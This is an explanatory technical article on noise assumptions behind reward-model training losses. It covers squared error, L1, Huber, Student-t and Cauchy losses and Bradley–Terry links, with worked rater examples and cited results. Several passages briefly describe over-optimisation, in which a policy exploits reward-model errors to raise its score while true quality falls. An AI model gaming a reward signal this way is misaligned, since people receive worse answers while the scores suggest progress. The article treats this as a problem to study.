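# Heavy-tailed and multimodal likelihood losses for training reward models

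## What does a reward model's training loss assume about human ratings?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. Developers train it on judgements from people or from another AI system, then use its scores to improve the language model that writes the answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces its origin to problems whose goals are hard to specify. For example, most people can tell a tactful reply from a clumsy one, but very few could write a program that does.

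Two raters may rate the same answer differently, because one of them was careless or because they want different things. Training reduces these ratings to a single score by minimizing a loss function, a formula for how badly the model's scores fit the ratings. Each of the common losses corresponds to an assumption about how ratings vary. Choosing a loss therefore means choosing, often without noticing, what counts as "the human rating" of an answer that raters disagree about.

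### From judgements to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides the procedure into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstration answers written by people. They then collect human judgements of the model's answers and train a reward model on those judgements. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, to score well on the reward model.

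The reward model usually starts as a language model too. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number, which they read off at the end of the answer.

The judgements come in two formats. In ratings, an annotator marks each answer on a fixed scale, and the reward model learns to predict the mark. In comparisons, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both for the same answers. Annotators marked each answer on a five-point scale (0 to 4 for helpfulness), then chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, and could not call a tie. The formats overlap heavily but carry different information, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness marks.

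In practice, reward models are mostly trained on comparisons. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) treats the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss, derived below, as the standard recipe, with labels from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Lambert notes that even when annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, developers most often keep only which response they preferred.

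Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning puts it to work. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from anything the reward model saw in training, so developers subtract a penalty. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ that the policy $\pi$ produces, they maximise

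$$\mathbb{E}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from it. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the policy favours answers that the starting model would almost never give. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include such a KL penalty.

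Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same scores. It samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

The optimiser works on the reward model's score, which is a proxy for what people want. Over-optimisation is the stage at which this score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the policy gets better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted.

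### Where learned reward models remain in use

For some tasks, developers no longer need a reward model trained on human ratings. They can automatically check the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run a program against a test suite, and reward the policy for passing. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, partly as an attempt to escape over-optimisation. It also notes that the approach's success has been limited to maths and code that are easy to check.

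Many tasks still depend on reward models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the effects of the prompts a model trains on and the source of its reward, which usually change together. In experiments on small open models, training on chat prompts with a reward model worked nearly as well for maths and code as training on maths prompts with a verifier. Gains on open-ended tasks, however, required a reward model. With a verifier, they plateaued regardless of the prompts.

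The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system in which rule-based checkers handle logic, instruction following and code, model-based verifiers handle science and engineering questions, and a learned reward model covers the rest. This reward model is generative, meaning that it is a language model that reasons about the answers before judging them. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses a generative reward model, which compares two answers and then outputs helpfulness scores and a ranking.

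Sources disagree on whether generative reward models are better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies using one by citing earlier findings that they generalise better than conventional Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of over-optimisation. Lambert reports that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. This disagreement matters less for noise assumptions, because both kinds can learn from the same labels. *RRC* (2026) trains a generative and a conventional model on the same 40,500 preference examples, and the developers of Step 3.5 Flash train their generative model with much the same pairwise loss as a conventional one.

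Rubrics are the other current approach to open-ended tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric as a set of explicit criteria for quality. A language-model judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. This shifts the difficulty to getting good verdicts from the judge.

### Three losses and the noise behind them

A likelihood loss assumes that each judgement arises from a true score plus noise. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this noise model gives to the annotators' actual judgements. Minimising it means finding the scores under which those judgements are most probable.

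Take ratings first. Let $s$ be the reward model's score for an answer and $r$ a rater's mark, and suppose that $r$ equals $s$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The negative log-probability density of the mark is

$$-\log p(r\mid s)=\frac{(r-s)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big).$$

If $\sigma$ is a fixed constant, the second term does not depend on the score and the factor $1/2\sigma^2$ only rescales the first. Squared error is what remains. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and slower-falling sides, with density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|r-s|/b}$ for a width $b$, and the same steps give

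$$-\log p(r\mid s)=\frac{|r-s|}{b}+\log 2b,$$

which leaves absolute error, also known as the L1 loss. Holding $\sigma$ or $b$ fixed is an assumption in its own right. It amounts to a claim that raters disagree equally about everything, from the capital of France to the ethics of eating meat.

A comparison yields no mark to subtract, so the noise has to enter somewhere else. Let $\Delta=s_A-s_B$ be the score difference between two answers, and suppose that a judge prefers A whenever $\Delta$ plus some noise $\varepsilon$ comes out above zero. If $\varepsilon$ follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve slightly fatter at the edges than the Gaussian, then

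$$P(A \text{ preferred})=P(\varepsilon>-\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. A difference of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives it 73% and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. For a chosen answer with score $s_c$ and a rejected one with score $s_r$, the negative log-likelihood is $\log(1+e^{-(s_c-s_r)})$. Liu and colleagues identify training a linear reward model with this loss as logistic regression on feature differences. They point out that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged. The logistic curve is more a convenience than a theory of judgement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the model as a local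 approximation and explicitly disclaims the view that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

Squared and absolute error are also minimized by different scores. Suppose several raters give one answer marks $r_i$, and we fit a single score $s$ to all of them. The derivative of $\sum_i (r_i-s)^2$ with respect to $s$ is $-2\sum_i(r_i-s)$, which is zero when $s$ is the mean of the marks. For $\sum_i|r_i-s|$, each mark below $s$ contributes $+1$ to the slope and each mark above contributes $-1$, so the sum stops falling at the median, where the contributions cancel. A reward model shares its parameters across many answers and doesn't fit each one separately, but with enough data and flexibility it approaches the mean of the marks each answer would receive under squared error, or the median under absolute error.

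These targets do not depend on the noise assumption being true. Squared error leads to the mean for any noise with finite variance. The Gaussian assumption gives a reason to want the mean, because under Gaussian noise the mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate of a single value that all raters were imperfectly reporting. If there is no such value, the mean is still a valid average, but it is unclear whether the policy should optimize an average.

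### Five raters and one answer

Suppose five raters score one answer, perhaps a blunt political joke, on a scale from 0 to 4, and they give it 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4.

Under squared error, the best score is the mean of the five ratings, 8/5 = 1.6. A Gaussian fitted to those ratings peaks at 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 1.96. It therefore treats a lukewarm rating as the most probable one, even though none of the five ratings is within 1.5 points of 1.6.

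Under L1, the best score is the median, 0. The two enthusiasts don't affect it, so changing their 4s to 1s would leave it at 0. The fitted Laplace distribution makes a 4 about twelve times less likely than a 0, although the actual ratings include two 4s and three 0s. The median is also unstable. If one of the three critics changed his rating to a 4, the mean would rise from 1.6 to 2.4, while the median would rise from 0 to 4.

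Suppose a second answer receives marks of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. Its mean is also 1.6, so a reward model that has learned the means gives a policy no reason to prefer either the mildly dull answer or the divisive one. Its median is 2, while the first answer's is 0, so L1 loss strongly favours the second. Either summary can be appropriate, depending on where the first answer's 4s came from. If raters entered them by accident, 0 summarises that answer better. If they represent the views of two-fifths of future users, 1.6 is the average satisfaction across all users, and using 0 would ignore those who liked the answer.

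Both losses fit a single number to the ratings, which cannot represent the split between raters in the example. One alternative is a Student-t or Huber loss, which reduces the influence of ratings far from the prediction. Another is a mixture likelihood, which gives each group of raters its own peak.

### Three things that "heavy-tailed" can describe

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tails shrink more slowly than exponentially. At a distance $t$ from the centre, Gaussian tails shrink roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$, and Laplace and logistic tails like $e^{-t}$, so all three standard losses assume light-tailed noise. Student-t tails are heavy because they shrink only like a negative power of $t$. L1 is a robust loss, meaning that it limits the influence of outliers, but the Laplace noise it assumes is not heavy-tailed in this sense.

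Writers on reward models apply the word to different objects, and arguments go wrong when they slide between them.

- *The noise that the loss assumes.* This is a modelling choice about raters: how often a mark lands far from the score that the model is trying to learn.
- *The spread of the learned scores.* This is a fact about the finished reward model's outputs across many answers. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, and the best model that Wang and colleagues trained gave benchmark answers scores from −33.50 to 2.654, where their regression models mostly stay within 0 to 4. A long range like that is suggestive, though two endpoints cannot establish how the tail behaves.
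- *The reward model's error.* This is the gap between the score and the true quality of an answer, over the answers that a policy might produce. It bears on over-optimisation most directly, because a policy in search of high scores will find answers that are good and also answers whose errors happen to be large and positive.

A developer can change the noise distribution that the loss assumes by editing one line of code. The tail of the reward model's error depends on the data, the network and the answers that policy training favors, so a heavy-tailed loss does not guarantee a light-tailed error.

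### Ratings against comparisons on matched data

Developers do use regression on ratings to train reward models, and it is competitive with the Bradley–Terry method. Wang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comparison of the two on properly matched data, using the same prompts and answers for both and collecting annotations in the format each method needs. They trained all their models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and evaluated them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two fixed answers higher.

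| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, started from the regression model | 93.7 |
| The same, with weights extrapolated further (ExPO) | 94.1 |

The scaled version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, according to how much better the annotators found the winner. Plain Bradley–Terry training scores lower than regression, and the scaling closes most of that gap. The remaining 0.3 points are too few to rank the methods, because sampling error alone is around half a point for a benchmark of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotation. They recommend Bradley–Terry models for RLHF, for their accuracy, and regression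 for filtering data, because its scores have a fixed meaning and so allow an absolute cut-off. RewardBench cannot show which loss holds up better under optimisation, because its answers are fixed and no policy is being optimised against the reward model.

The team had also filtered the labels heavily. Three to five annotators compared each pair, and the team averaged the three most similar judgements. They then dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three lay more than two steps apart, and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, as it must when the filter selects for agreement. The three-most-similar rule came from the team's earlier work on the ratings. For the five raters above, it would keep the three 0s and discard both 4s. The resulting label of 0 shows no sign of disagreement, and squared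 error and L1 then give the same answer. The near-tie between regression and Bradley–Terry training was therefore measured on data with most of the disagreement already removed.

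## How do heavy-tailed losses treat ratings far from the prediction?

If a developer keeps all five marks for the political joke, including the two 4s that Wang and colleagues' filter would drop, the training loss determines how much those 4s count. During training, each mark pulls on the model's score in proportion to the slope of the loss at that mark. Under squared error, the pull grows with the distance between mark and score. Under L1, every mark pulls equally hard. Under a heavy-tailed loss such as Student-t, the pull grows with distance at first and then fades, so the most distant marks have almost no effect.

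### Huber, Student-t and Cauchy losses

Let $e=r-s$ be the gap between a rater's mark and the model's score. Huber loss joins the two familiar losses at a threshold $\delta$:

$$\ell_\delta(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2, & |e|\le\delta,\\[2pt] \delta\left(|e|-\tfrac12\delta\right), & |e|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

The gradient of the Huber loss equals the error in magnitude up to $\delta$ and stays at $\delta$ for larger errors. This limit makes the loss robust, although the matching noise distribution, which has a Gaussian centre and Laplace tails, is light-tailed.

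Student-t loss comes from a distribution with two settings, a scale $\tau$ and a number of degrees of freedom $\nu$. A smaller $\nu$ means heavier tails, and a very large one gives back the Gaussian. With both settings fixed, the loss and its pull are

$$\ell(e)=\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{\nu\tau^2}\right),\qquad |\ell'(e)|=\frac{(\nu+1)\,|e|}{\nu\tau^2+e^2}.$$

Cauchy loss is the case $\nu=1$, where the loss is $\log(1+e^2/\tau^2)$. The table compares the pull of each loss at three errors and gives the score that minimises each loss for the marks 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4. The scales and the Huber threshold are 1, and squared error includes the usual factor of one half.

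| Loss | Pull at error 1 | At 4 | At 10 | Best score for the five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 4 | 10 | 1.6 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Huber | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Cauchy | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Huber and L1 have the same pull at every error in the table but different best scores, because they differ at small errors. Huber acts like squared error near the three 0s, so the 4s raise its best score slightly. For these ratings the best Huber score is $2\delta/3$, which moves from the median towards the mean as the threshold $\delta$ grows and reaches the mean of 1.6 at $\delta=2.4$. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls this minimiser the "Huber mean" and shows that it always moves between the median and the mean as the threshold changes.

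A developer can also justify Huber loss by how bad they consider errors of different sizes, without a theory of noise. Taggart describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology chose a way to score its temperature forecasts. The staff thought that five errors of 1°C were better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, which rules out absolute error. They also preferred a 9°C error and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C. This rules out squared error, which slightly favors the second pair (an average of 40 against 40.5). Huber loss with a threshold of 3 satisfies both preferences.

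The thresholds in recent work on scoring text are small. *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) uses 0.1 on essay marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025), which trains a language model to judge translations, uses 5 points on a 0–100 scale because human scores are often noisy and inconsistent. On a scale from 0 to 4, these thresholds would be 0.4 and 0.2. Huber is close to L1 at such settings, and the best scores for the five raters would be 0.27 and 0.13.

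When ratings split evenly between two distant values, Huber loss can leave the score undetermined over a wide range. Suppose four raters give an answer 0, 0, 4 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. With a threshold of 1, the total loss is the same for every score from 1 to 3, because moving the score towards one pair of ratings reduces the loss from that pair by as much as it increases the loss from the other. *One-Shot Localisation of the Global Minimum of a Noisy One-Dimensional Function* (2026) derives this for a label that takes either of two values with equal chance.

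### Why L1 caps the pull and Student-t lets it fade

The difference comes from the tails of the two noise models. Laplace tails shrink exponentially, so each extra point of distance adds the same amount to the L1 loss. Student-t tails shrink only as a power of the distance, so at large distances each doubling adds a roughly fixed amount to the loss, about 2.8 for 3 degrees of freedom. Moving the predicted score from 5 points away from the rating to 4 lowers the Student-t loss by 0.78, while moving it from 41 to 40 lowers it by only 0.10. The L1 loss falls by 1 in both cases.

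A Student-t distribution is an average of many Gaussians that share a centre and differ in width. Under this model, some ratings come from precise raters and others from erratic ones, and a rating far from the prediction probably came from an erratic one. Up to sign, the gradient with respect to the prediction is the error $e$ multiplied by a weight, $(\nu+1)/(\nu\tau^2+e^2)$, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom and $\tau$ is the scale. The weight is the expected precision of a rating with that error. With 3 degrees of freedom and unit scale, it is 1.33 at an error of 0, 0.21 at 4 and 0.04 at 10. Student-t regression is therefore squared-error regression with a weight on each rating, and training recomputes the weights as the predictions change.

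All of this assumes that the model's score is roughly right and the distant rating is wrong, but early in training the reverse can easily be true. Wang and colleagues tried starting a regression model from a finished Bradley–Terry model, whose scores ran from about −35 to 5, far outside the range of the ratings. The result was no better than regression alone, and they point to the extremely large initial losses as a likely reason. Losses whose pull fades with distance have the opposite problem. If the score is −35 and the rating is 2, squared error pulls with a strength of 37, but Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom pulls with a strength of 0.11, which leaves the model's mistake almost uncorrected. An obvious workaround is to train with squared error or Huber first and switch once the scores are in range.

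### The five raters under a Cauchy loss

A fading pull also changes the shape of the problem. Squared error, L1 and Huber are convex, so a single score has no false minimum to get stuck in. Student-t and Cauchy losses are not. For the five raters, the Cauchy loss with unit scale is

$$L(s)=3\log(1+s^2)+2\log\left(1+(4-s)^2\right).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $5s^3-32s^2+53s-8=0$, which has three solutions. Two are local minima, at 0.17 with a loss of 5.59 and at 3.51 with a loss of 8.20. The third, at 2.72, is a local maximum with a loss of 8.32.

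The lower minimum is near the three critics' ratings. Gradient descent on this one score reaches it from any starting point below 2.72, but from 3 or 4 it stops at 3.51, near the two enthusiasts' ratings. The loss there is higher than at the mean of 1.6, where it is 7.63. In a real reward model, the starting point for each answer depends on everything else the network has learned, so which group's ratings the score ends up near may be partly due to chance in training.

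If one rater changed a 0 to a 4, the score that minimizes the loss would jump from 0.17 to 3.83. With two raters at 0 and two at 4, the loss is equally low at its two minima, 0.27 and 3.73.

A heavy-tailed loss with one centre favours one group of raters and discounts the other, so neither minimum represents the split. For example, a Cauchy distribution centred on 0.17 makes a 4 about fifteen times less likely than a 0, even though two of the five raters gave a 4.

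Whether the loss has two minima also depends on the scale. For these ratings, the Cauchy loss has only one minimum once its scale exceeds about 1.14, and at a scale of 2 that minimum is at 0.65. The Student-t loss with 3 degrees of freedom and unit scale also has only one minimum, at 0.50.

### Learning the scale and the degrees of freedom

The scale $\tau$ determines which errors count as far. Under a Student-t loss, a rating's pull on the prediction peaks at an error of $\sqrt{\nu}\,\tau$, so halving the scale halves the error at which discounting starts. The right scale depends on the units of the ratings. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026), a method for predicting numbers with language models, standardises the target values before training, so an error of 1 is one standard deviation.

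Alternatively, the model can learn the scale. The full negative log-likelihood of a mark is

$$\log\tau+\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{\nu\tau^2}\right)+c(\nu),$$

where $c(\nu)$ collects the terms that involve only the degrees of freedom. The first term charges the model for a wide distribution and the second for marks that the distribution fails to cover. A model that outputs a separate scale for each answer can therefore report a narrow spread for the capital of France and a wide one for the joke. It would still put a single peak in the middle of that spread.

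Discrete ratings can make a learned scale collapse to zero. In the five-rater example, with the Cauchy centre fixed at 0, shrinking the scale raises the density at the three central ratings faster than it lowers the density at the two distant ones. The total loss therefore falls without limit, and the best fit is an infinitely thin spike at 0. A Student-t collapses in the same way whenever the ratio of identical ratings to the rest exceeds $\nu$. With 3 degrees of freedom, this happens when more than three-quarters of the raters agree, which is not rare on a five-point scale. A Gaussian collapses only if all the ratings agree. Developers who want a learned scale with heavy tails need to set a minimum for it.

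In principle, the degrees of freedom can be learned too, by including $c(\nu)$ in the loss. But bounded ratings contain little information about them, because they describe how often ratings land very far from the prediction, and a range of 0 to 4 leaves little room for that. In *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026) fix the value at 5 because they consider it hard to optimise alongside the other parameters. They tested five values on a toy problem, and mean squared error was about 1 for every value from 5 to 15, but 424 for a value of 2. The large error at 2 probably reflects their formula for the scale parameter more than the heavy tails. They set this parameter to $\hat\sigma\sqrt{(\nu-2)/\nu}+10^{-5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the spread of the network's predictions, so at $\nu=2$ it is 0.00001 whatever the spread.

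### What counts as an outlier on a five-point scale?

A rating on a scale from 0 to 4 can differ from the model's score by at most 4 points, provided that the score stays within the scale, whereas a faulty thermometer can be off by hundreds of degrees. At a distance of 4 points, the gradient of a Student-t loss with 3 degrees of freedom and unit scale is still 73% of its maximum, so the loss behaves much like L1. Stronger discounting needs a smaller scale or heavier tails, but the "outliers" it discounts are then just ratings from people who chose the opposite end of the scale from the prediction.

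A rating can be far from the prediction for several reasons. Either of the two raters who gave the joke a 4 may have clicked the wrong button, misread the rubric and thought that 4 meant "most offensive", or given everything a 4 to finish sooner. Or both may have found the joke funny.

The loss depends only on the distance between mark and score, which is the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes other data. Slips should be scattered at random across answers. A misread rubric produces marks that run opposite to everyone else's, and a careless rater's marks barely vary with the answer. In a sincere minority, the same people consistently like the same sort of joke and would give it the same mark next week. A developer who has rater identities and some repeated ratings can check for these patterns before choosing a loss. Without that data, using a heavy-tailed loss means assuming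 that distant marks are mostly mistakes. Whether it would be fair to discount a sincere minority is a separate question.

### Evidence from translation scores and small neural networks

The closest test on human ratings comes from machine translation. *PEAR* (2026) presents a model that reads a source text and two translations and predicts the difference between their human quality scores. Its developers trained it on about 7 million pairs with coarser scores and then on 6 million with detailed error annotations. When several annotators had scored the same translation in the second set, the developers kept each score as a separate training example, which preserved the annotators' disagreements.

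They then swapped Huber loss for squared error and changed nothing else. They tested both 560-million-parameter versions on the 2024 round of an annual competition for translation metrics.

| Loss | Agreement with humans on ranking systems | On comparing individual translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 80.6 | 57.6 | 69.1 |
| Huber | 80.9 | 57.9 | 69.4 |

The gain is 0.3 points on each measure, and the developers report no significance test for it. By comparison, the average fell by 0.5 when they removed a training term that encourages the prediction to change sign when the two translations are swapped. They suggest that Huber stabilises learning because the score differences are heavy-tailed, but they did not test this. They chose a threshold of 4.5 after seeing no large differences between 2 and 8. This is mild evidence for capping the influence of distant ratings,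 but not for or against letting that influence shrink as the distance grows.

Tan and colleagues report a larger gain from Huber, but against a different baseline. They reward their translation judge for ranking two translations correctly, then subtract a Huber penalty for errors in its scores. The penalty raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.1% on whole systems and from 52.7% to 54.8% on individual translations. That baseline had no penalty, so a squared-error penalty might have done as well.

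The main evidence on Student-t losses involves no human ratings. Hsia and colleagues trained Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. They compared Gaussian, skewed and Student-t likelihoods on artificial data with known noise and on two real tasks, predicting a power plant's output and Germany's electricity demand. They used small networks and ran each configuration with 30 random seeds.

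On the real tasks, with nine network shapes each, the Student-t likelihood had significantly lower absolute error in all 18 cases. On squared error, it did better in 11 cases, the Gaussian did better in 3, and neither was clearly better in 4. Surprisingly, on the artificial data, the likelihood that matched the noise was often not the best. Student-t frequently did better on Gaussian noise, and the Gaussian sometimes did better on Student-t noise.

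Some of these wins may have little to do with outliers. In one test with 3,000 examples, a network four layers deep and eight units wide had a mean squared error of 121 under the Gaussian likelihood and 18 under Student-t. A shallower network had an error below 1 with either likelihood. The deep Gaussian network had evidently failed to learn the underlying curve, so Student-t helped there by improving the optimisation.

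The result was reversed for lognormal noise, which is skewed, with one long tail. The Gaussian had lower squared error than the Student-t in all eight of the tests with 10,000 examples. Hsia and colleagues attribute this to distant points pulling the Student-t centre towards them. The pulls in the first table suggest the opposite, that Student-t discounts the long tail and so settles below the mean, which minimises squared error. Ratings can also be skewed, for instance when most raters give an answer a 4 and a few give it a 0.

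Neither PEAR's ablation nor the neural-network study measures over-optimisation, because neither optimises a policy against models trained with the different losses. PEAR's developers did use their Huber-trained model to pick translations from lists of 100 candidates, which resembles best-of-n, but they compared it with other metrics, not with the squared-error version. *ADPO* (2025), which presents a method for training policies from preferences, adds Cauchy noise to synthetic rewards in some experiments. This makes the data heavy-tailed, which is separate from the choice of regression loss. No published experiment appears to train a language-model reward model on human ratings with a Student-t or Cauchy loss and compare it directly with squared error, even on a fixed benchmark.

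## What do heavy tails mean when the data are comparisons?

With comparisons, the noise assumption determines the link function, the curve that turns a score difference $\Delta$ into a probability of preference. For symmetric noise, $P(A\text{ preferred})=F(\Delta)$, where $F(\Delta)$ is the probability that the noise falls below $\Delta$. Bradley–Terry uses logistic noise. Noise with heavier tails gives a link that approaches 0 and 1 more slowly.

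### Gaussian, logistic and Cauchy links

The Gaussian link, proposed by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, is the older alternative to Bradley–Terry. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes both. In Thurstone's model, each answer's reward varies around its own mean with Gaussian noise, so the difference between two rewards is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Bradley–Terry uses a logistic distribution for the difference instead. A Cauchy distribution gives a third link, with much heavier tails.

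The table shows the loss under each link when the model scores the losing answer above the winning one by a margin of 1, 5 or 10. All three distributions have unit scale. The pull is again the slope of the loss.

| Link | $P(A\text{ preferred})$ | Loss at 1 | At 5 | At 10 | Pull at 5 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\Phi(\Delta)$ | 1.8 | 15.1 | 53.2 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| Logistic | $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ | 1.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
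| Cauchy | $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan\Delta$ | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

When a label strongly contradicts the model, the Gaussian link behaves like squared error and the logistic link behaves like L1. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic link, so it already caps the influence of a contradicting label. Switching from it to a heavy-tailed link therefore helps less than switching from squared error to Student-t does on ratings. Under the Cauchy link, a contradicting label's influence shrinks toward zero as the contradiction grows, but the loss is no longer convex, as with the Cauchy loss on ratings.

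The three scales are not directly comparable, since a margin of 1 means an 84% preference under the Gaussian link, 73% under the logistic and 75% under the Cauchy. They become comparable if the unit for each link is the margin that gives a 75% preference. When a label contradicts a margin of five such units, the loss is 7.9 under the Gaussian link, 5.5 under the logistic and 2.8 under the Cauchy. The order is the same as before rescaling, but the Gaussian loss is much closer to the other two.

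### Heavy tails stretch the scores of lopsided pairs

Heavy-tailed noise means the model needs a larger margin to express a near-certain preference. To give answer A a 99% chance, the model has to set a margin that only 1% of the noise could overturn, and a heavy-tailed distribution puts that last 1% far from the center. This table gives the margin for several preferences, as a multiple of the margin for a 75% preference.

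| Link | 75% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 3.1 | 31.8 | 318 |

Suppose nearly every rater prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" as the capital of France, and three-quarters prefer one joke to another. Under Bradley–Terry, the first margin is about four times the second. Under a Cauchy link, it is more than thirty times the second, and a few extra raters agreeing about Paris could make it ten times larger still. So a loss chosen because it gives less weight to outlying labels can produce extreme scores, which becomes a problem once a policy is optimised against them.

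Links also differ in testable ways, because score differences add up along a chain of comparisons. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Gaussian link predicts that 91% will prefer A to C, the logistic link 90% and the Cauchy link 85%. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) uses this kind of information to learn the link instead of assuming it. The method alternates between fitting the scores under the current link and fitting a new link, which only has to be symmetric and non-decreasing. Yamasaki reports better predictions and rankings on synthetic data and on football, baseball and tennis results, although fitting the scores under a learned link is generally no longer a convex problem. The same tennis players meet repeatedly, but most answers in language-model preference datasets appear in only one or two pairs, so these datasets have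 far fewer chains to learn from.

### Unanimous pairs have no finite best margin

If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer A, the loss on that pair is smallest at the margin where the link equals $p$. Under Bradley–Terry, that margin is 0.41 for $p=0.6$. For $p=1$, no margin minimises the loss, because none of the three links reaches 1 and every increase in the margin lowers the loss. Yamasaki notes the classical version of this problem, in which a player who wins or loses every match can receive an infinite rating.

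Reward-model training runs into this all the time. When a dataset has one label per pair, every pair is unanimous.

The tail of the link determines how fast the margin grows. At a margin of 10, the size of the loss gradient is 0.00005 under the logistic link and 0.003 under the Cauchy link, about 70 times as large. If gradient descent runs on one isolated pair with a step size of 1 and a starting margin of 0, the logistic margin reaches about 7 after a thousand steps and about 14 after a million, while the Cauchy margin reaches about 10 and then about 99.

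In a real reward model, the pairs share parameters, so fitting the other pairs counteracts the growth of the margin, and developers stop training long before a million passes. These effects set no definite limit on the margin, but a penalty on large scores does. A penalty of $\theta^2/2\sigma^2$ on each answer's score $\theta$ is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$. With this penalty, the logistic link and a single pair, the best margin is 0.67 for $\sigma^2=1$ and 3.9 for $\sigma^2=100$. The size of a unanimous pair's margin therefore depends mostly on the penalty and the length of training.

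### Generalised Bradley–Terry models for graded comparisons

Some annotators say how much better the winner is, and that can separate a landslide from a narrow win without many raters per pair. Wang and colleagues used such grades to multiply each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, build the grades into the likelihood. Let $r$ be the grade, positive when A is better. Their model is

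$$p(r\mid\Delta)\;\propto\; f(r)\,e^{r\Delta},$$

where $f$, the "root law", is the distribution of grades that raters would give to two equally good answers. The developer specifies only $f$. The loss follows as

$$\Phi_f(\Delta)-r\Delta,\qquad \Phi_f(\Delta)=\log\int e^{r\Delta}f(r)\,dr,$$

and its slope is the grade that the model expects minus the grade that the rater gave. If only the grades −1 and +1 are possible and equally likely, the result is Bradley–Terry with scores on half the usual scale. A Gaussian root law on an unlimited scale gives squared error between the grade and the score difference, as Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) show in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, which adapts these losses to language models.

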